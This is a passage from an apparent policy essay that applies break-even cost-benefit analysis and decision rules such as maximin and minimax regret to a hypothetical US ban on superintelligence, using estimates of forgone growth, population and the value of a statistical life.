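The memo also encourages agencies to repeal rules whose predicted benefits have not appeared. This is sensible for a rule that was supposed to reduce accidents and didn't, but risky for a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. Years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether the danger was real, while the rule's visible costs would keep accumulating.

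Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the shorter deadlines leave OIRA almost no time to examine a repeal's economic effects. He thinks the memo in effect tells officials to ignore analysis that shows deregulation is costly. Fraas and colleagues believe the cost budget has effectively replaced the test of whether benefits justify costs. Both criticisms go too far as descriptions of the written policy, since Clark keeps that test and asks for numbers. They are stronger as predictions of how agencies will behave, because an agency under pressure to find ten repeals has little reason to look hard for the benefits that would be lost.

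The critics accept that earlier presidents also pushed through rules that the analysis did not support, but their larger worry is precedent. Shapiro expects that a future president who favours regulation will see little reason to require detailed analysis of strict new rules. Such a president could restrict AI by describing the danger without quantifying it and leaving out the economic growth AI might bring.

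Fraas and colleagues want Congress's own analysts, at the Congressional Budget Office or the Government Accountability Office, to estimate the effects of major regulations and repeals. The public would then have estimates from someone other than the agency defending the decision. Like Circular A-4, though, this proposal would apply to the new department's rules and not to the ban itself.

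## A worked assessment of a national ban

An analyst can combine the steps into one calculation even if the figures for growth and danger are guesses. The example below is for a permanent US ban on superintelligence, and a reasonable analyst could replace any of its inputs.

This break-even analysis asks how much a ban would have to lower the chance of extinction to make up for the growth the country gave up:

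$$\text{Break-even cut in risk} = \frac{\text{forgone gain}}{\text{population} \times \text{VSL}}$$

### The starting case

The estimate of the forgone gain comes from Sytsma, who valued AI agents through 2045 at 1.2 to 2.8 years of output. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*, report that a federal debt of $32.2 trillion was 100.03% of US output in the fiscal year that ended in September. Output was therefore about $32 trillion, which puts the forgone gain at $38 trillion to $90 trillion.

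The Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the U.S. population at 341.8 million. At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the loss of everyone in the country is valued at about $4,850 trillion, or 150 years of U.S. output.

The ban breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, which is the forgone gain divided by this figure.

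That range is narrower than the real uncertainty because its two ends come from the same simulations and differ only in how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. The starting case also assumes that AI agents would certainly have arrived, that the ban removes all the danger, and that the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately, so the deaths need no discounting.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Removing that risk would be worth $485 trillion, more than five times the ban's highest estimated cost. If the risk is instead 0.38%, as superforecasters estimate, removing it would be worth $18 trillion, less than half the lowest estimated cost.

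### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one part of the starting case. The last column shows how high the risk of extinction must be without the ban for the ban to break even.

| Change | Forgone gain (trillion dollars) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38–90 | 0.8–1.8% |
| 50% chance that transformative AI would have arrived | 19–45 | 0.4–0.9% |
| Growth discounted at 3% instead of 8% | 71–167 | 1.5–3.4% |
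| Growth gap lasts forever | 77–246 | 1.6–5.1% |
| VSL of $6.6 million | 38–90 | 1.7–4.0% |
| Extinction would come in ten years, with deaths discounted at 8% | 38–90 | 1.7–4.0% |
| AI would also have given everyone one more year of life | 160–211 | 3.3–4.3% |
| Ban removes only a fifth of the risk | 38–90 | 4.0–9.2% |

The second row is less favourable to a ban than it looks. A 50% chance that transformative AI arrives lowers the overall break-even risk to 0.4–0.9%, but it also halves the chance of the danger AI brings. For a ban to break even, the chance that AI kills everyone if it does arrive must still be 0.8–1.8%.

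Sytsma did not publish equivalent totals for a 3% discount rate, so the 3% row is an approximation. It assumes steady growth of 2% a year without agents and 3.15% or 4.5% with them, because those paths reproduce Sytsma's totals at 8%. Growth speeds up over time in Sytsma's simulations, so the true increase is probably larger.

The lower rate matters much less if the analyst also discounts the deaths. If extinction would come in ten years and the VSL stays fixed, the break-even risk is 1.7–4.0% with everything discounted at 8% and 2.0–4.6% at 3%.

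The perpetual growth gap uses Sytsma's figures of 2.4 to 7.7 years of output. Jones's formula, which converts income into welfare, offers a check. If consumption per person grew forever at 4.6% with agents instead of 2%, the highest acceptable risk would be 2.9% at a μ of 2 and 8.9% at a μ of 1.25. The second figure is above Sytsma's range mainly because Jones discounts the future much less.

Longer lives can change the answer more than extra income does, as in Jones's model. If people have 40 years left on average, a VSL of $14.2 million makes each year worth $355,000. One more year for every American is then worth $121 trillion, which is more than all the growth in the starting case. Each extra year adds 2.5 percentage points to the break-even risk, so ten extra years would add 25. Discounting at 3% cuts the first year's addition to about 1.3 points, because that year comes at the end of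 a person's life. Longer lives add nothing to the break-even risk if AI that stays legal under the ban could make the same medical advances.

The last row applies when other countries continue development. The ban must still remove 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points of risk, but if it removes only a fifth of the total risk, the total must be five times that amount. A 3% risk would therefore justify a ban that every country joined but not one that the United States adopted alone. If the country could import some of AI's gains and lost only 60% of the growth, as in the earlier example, the break-even risk would fall to 2.4–5.5%.

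*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rival states, has similar thresholds. At one level of expected harm, a state pauses if its rival also pauses, and at another it pauses even if its rival keeps racing. In what the paper calls a "trust game", both states would prefer to pause together, but neither wants to pause alone. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than every break-even figure in the table.

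The $6.6 million VSL is the bottom of the US health department's range. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a much lower value from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued human extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 using $50,000 a life. A good reason to reject that value is that all Americans together would be worth $17 trillion, so even a ban that prevented certain extinction would fail the test.

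The break-even risk depends most on the share of the risk that a ban removes and the years of life lost under it. Output and population, the most exact inputs, hardly affect it. Changing several inputs at once widens the range a great deal. With a 50% chance of arrival, the top of the health department's VSL range ($21.5 million) and the lower growth estimate, the ban breaks even at a risk of 0.3%. With a perpetual growth gap, one extra year of life and a ban that removes a fifth of the danger, the break-even risk can reach 38%. It falls to 27% if the analyst stops counting gains in the futures where everyone dies.

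### Choosing without probabilities

Someone still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below the break-even figure, and many people doubt that anyone can do this for superintelligence. Economists use the terms "deep uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can give credible probabilities.

Circular A-4 lets agencies use separate scenarios, but the law professor Daniel Farber objects that it doesn't explain how to construct them or what to do with them afterwards. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) reviews the methods that agencies could use.

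Farber starts with a well-known experiment in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to back. These preferences are inconsistent, because red and blue can't both make up less than half of the second urn. But Farber thinks the same caution can be reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger give completely different answers, people may not understand the danger at all, and the truth could be something neither model includes.

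The methods are easiest to compare using four outcomes. The table gives each outcome's value in trillions of dollars, relative to a country with the ban and under the higher growth estimate. "Unsafe" AI is AI that would kill everyone.

| | AI would be safe | AI would be unsafe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| No ban | +90 | −4,850 | −4,850 | 4,850 |

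*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises economists for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm them. The paper instead examines such a system's incentives to help or harm people. If only half of misaligned systems would kill everyone, the chance of building a misaligned one would have to be twice as high for the ban to break even.

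*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the formal rules. A decision-maker first discards any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Neither option in the table can be discarded this way. But if a rival were certain to build the same system anyway, the ban would save nobody if AI was unsafe and would lose some growth if it was safe. The government could then reject the ban without knowing any probabilities.

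**Maximin.** Under this rule, the decision-maker looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{s}\ w(c,s)$$

Here *c* is the option, *s* is the state of the world and *w* is the resulting welfare. Given the figures in the table, the government would choose the ban, because losing nothing is better than losing 4,850.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has made a limited case for the maximin rule. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce wellbeing, but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so bad that removing it is still worth the cost. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support action in both. Maximin makes a difference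 only in the other two, when the distribution of harm has fat tails or when nobody can assign probabilities.

A ban on superintelligence could meet the fourth condition, but Sunstein also sees a difficulty when removing a danger means giving up very large gains. Farber calls maximin a "blunt tool" for the same reason. Under maximin, the government would still choose the ban in the table if the safe outcome were worth 90,000 instead of 90, or if the chance of unsafe AI were one in a billion. Maximin also cannot rank the two options if a rival might build an unsafe system despite the ban, because extinction is then the worst outcome of both.

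Sunstein does not consider the matter settled. He ends a later essay, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

**Minimax regret.** The statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin's pessimism in 1951 and suggested looking at regret instead. Regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best the decision-maker could have done in the same state of the world. The decision-maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret:

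$$\min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \left[\max_{d}\ w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the best result available in state *s* from any option *d*. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that the approach is popular in infrastructure planning, where people sometimes call it "least worst regret". Planners like it because it is cautious and needs no probabilities.

In the table, a government's regret would be 90 if it banned safe AI and 4,850 if it allowed unsafe AI, so this rule again favours the ban. Unlike maximin, it still favours the ban if a rival might build an unsafe system anyway, because in some futures the ban would have saved everyone.

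Lost gains count under minimax regret, so a more optimistic growth scenario can reverse the result. Twenty years of 30% growth would be worth about 220 years of today's output at Sytsma's discount rate, or $7,100 trillion. The ban would then carry the largest regret, so the government would allow superintelligence. This reversal depends on counting gains in money. At a μ of 2, even unlimited riches for 20 years are worth at most 20 years of today's consumption, so the government would choose the ban.

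Neither rule needs probabilities, but both depend heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes. An analyst who leaves out explosive growth as too far-fetched has judged its probability without stating a number. Dominitz and Manski treat the choice of possible states as the part of a decision that takes intelligence. The analyst can err by excluding scenarios that nobody knows enough to rule out, or by including scenarios that the available evidence does rule out.

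Farber prefers a compromise called α-maxmin, in which officials take a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. The weight on the worst, α, reflects how pessimistic they want to be. Without a ban, the average is 90 × (1 − α) − 4,850 × α, which is positive only if α is below 1.8%. Farber likes the method because the arithmetic is simple and it leaves the value judgement to elected or appointed officials. With only two possible outcomes, though, α enters the calculation exactly as a probability of extinction would. Officials who can't agree on whether the risk is above 1.8% are unlikely to find it easier to agree on whether α should be.

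### Testing a ban in many futures

In robust decision-making, a method RAND researchers developed, analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, so they don't have to choose one set. They look for policies that do reasonably well in most of the runs. Then they identify the conditions under which each policy fails, redesign it and test it again.

The method becomes useful when the analyst varies the size of the risk, how much of it the ban removes and how much growth is at stake. It would add little with only the four outcomes in the table, where the ban does badly if AI is safe and allowing AI does very badly if it isn't. A small version could use three levels of risk, two levels of effectiveness and three estimates of forgone growth (1.2, 2.8 and 7.7 years of output), making 18 futures. The table shows how many of the three growth estimates leave the ban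 with a net benefit for each combination of risk and effectiveness.

| Risk of extinction without the ban | Ban removes all of it | Ban removes a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3% | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The ban passes in seven of the 18 futures. This doesn't mean it has a 39% chance of being right, because the futures may not be equally likely. The ban always fails at the lowest risk and nearly always passes at the highest. At a 3% risk, the result depends mostly on whether other countries join.

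An analyst could then test a ban that takes effect only once other countries adopt one too. If they never did, the United States would avoid a loss in seven of the nine futures in the right-hand column, but miss a benefit in the other two. The analyst might next look for a policy for those two futures, such as strict limits on the most dangerous systems while negotiations continue.

*Shaping the future under uncertainty*, a September 2026 blog post from the UK Government Actuary's Department, lists AI among the subjects for which nobody can forecast a single future. It recommends scenario analysis and stress tests to find decisions that hold up across many futures, but acknowledges that departments still struggle to apply these methods consistently.

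Robust decision-making still requires someone to decide what counts as doing reasonably well, and no policy does well in every scenario. A permanent ban can sacrifice 7.7 years of output for no benefit, and allowing superintelligence can kill everyone. A government that found both outcomes unacceptable would have to look for a third policy. If it found none, it would again have to weigh one failure against the other.

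### Should cost-benefit analysis decide?

Some critics would reject the whole exercise because it treats everyone's survival as something a government may trade for income. The American VSL is based on the extra pay workers receive for agreeing to do dangerous jobs. People who would die in an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the risk, and many of them might never have shared in the gains.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition requires comparing costs with benefits, so a system's expected value could be high or low whether or not it met them.

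Another objection is that some of the values at stake can't be measured in a common unit. After calculating the forgone gain, Sytsma writes that no economic model can resolve conflicts between values such as human autonomy and material abundance. If AI made all the important decisions and everyone lived comfortably, the calculation above would show a large gain and no loss. People who think humanity should govern itself would see a loss, and raising the VSL would not account for it.

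Another weakness of the method is that defensible inputs give break-even risks from 0.3% to 38%, so officials could present a political choice as a technical finding.

Farber accepts that there is a plausible case for letting officials weigh such catastrophes by intuition, but he argues that intuition works poorly for events far outside anyone's experience, so even imperfect analysis should help. He adds that the White House reviewers think in economic terms. If analysts offer them nothing on catastrophe, they may give it little weight in the name of rigour.

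Break-even figures suit this purpose because they make each side's assumptions explicit. A supporter of an American ban who accepts the starting case must argue that the ban itself would remove about one or two percentage points of risk. Citing a 10% danger is not enough if other countries would create most of it anyway. An opponent must argue that the ban would remove less risk than that, that AI would greatly lengthen lives, or that the growth at stake is much larger than Sytsma's estimate.

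A vote on a ban implies a price on lives even if the legislator refuses to calculate one. Suppose a legislator believes that a ban would remove a 10% risk of extinction and cost $90 trillion, and votes against it because of the cost. That vote implies a value of no more than $2.6 million per American life, less than a fifth of the value the government uses for road safety. Voting for a ban that costs the same but is expected to remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk implies a value of $260 million or more per life. Either legislator may have reasons unrelated to the value of lives, such as a belief in free enquiry or an objection to imposing risks without consent. Those reasons can be good, but the legislator would have to defend them openly, because the official value of a life would not support the vote.
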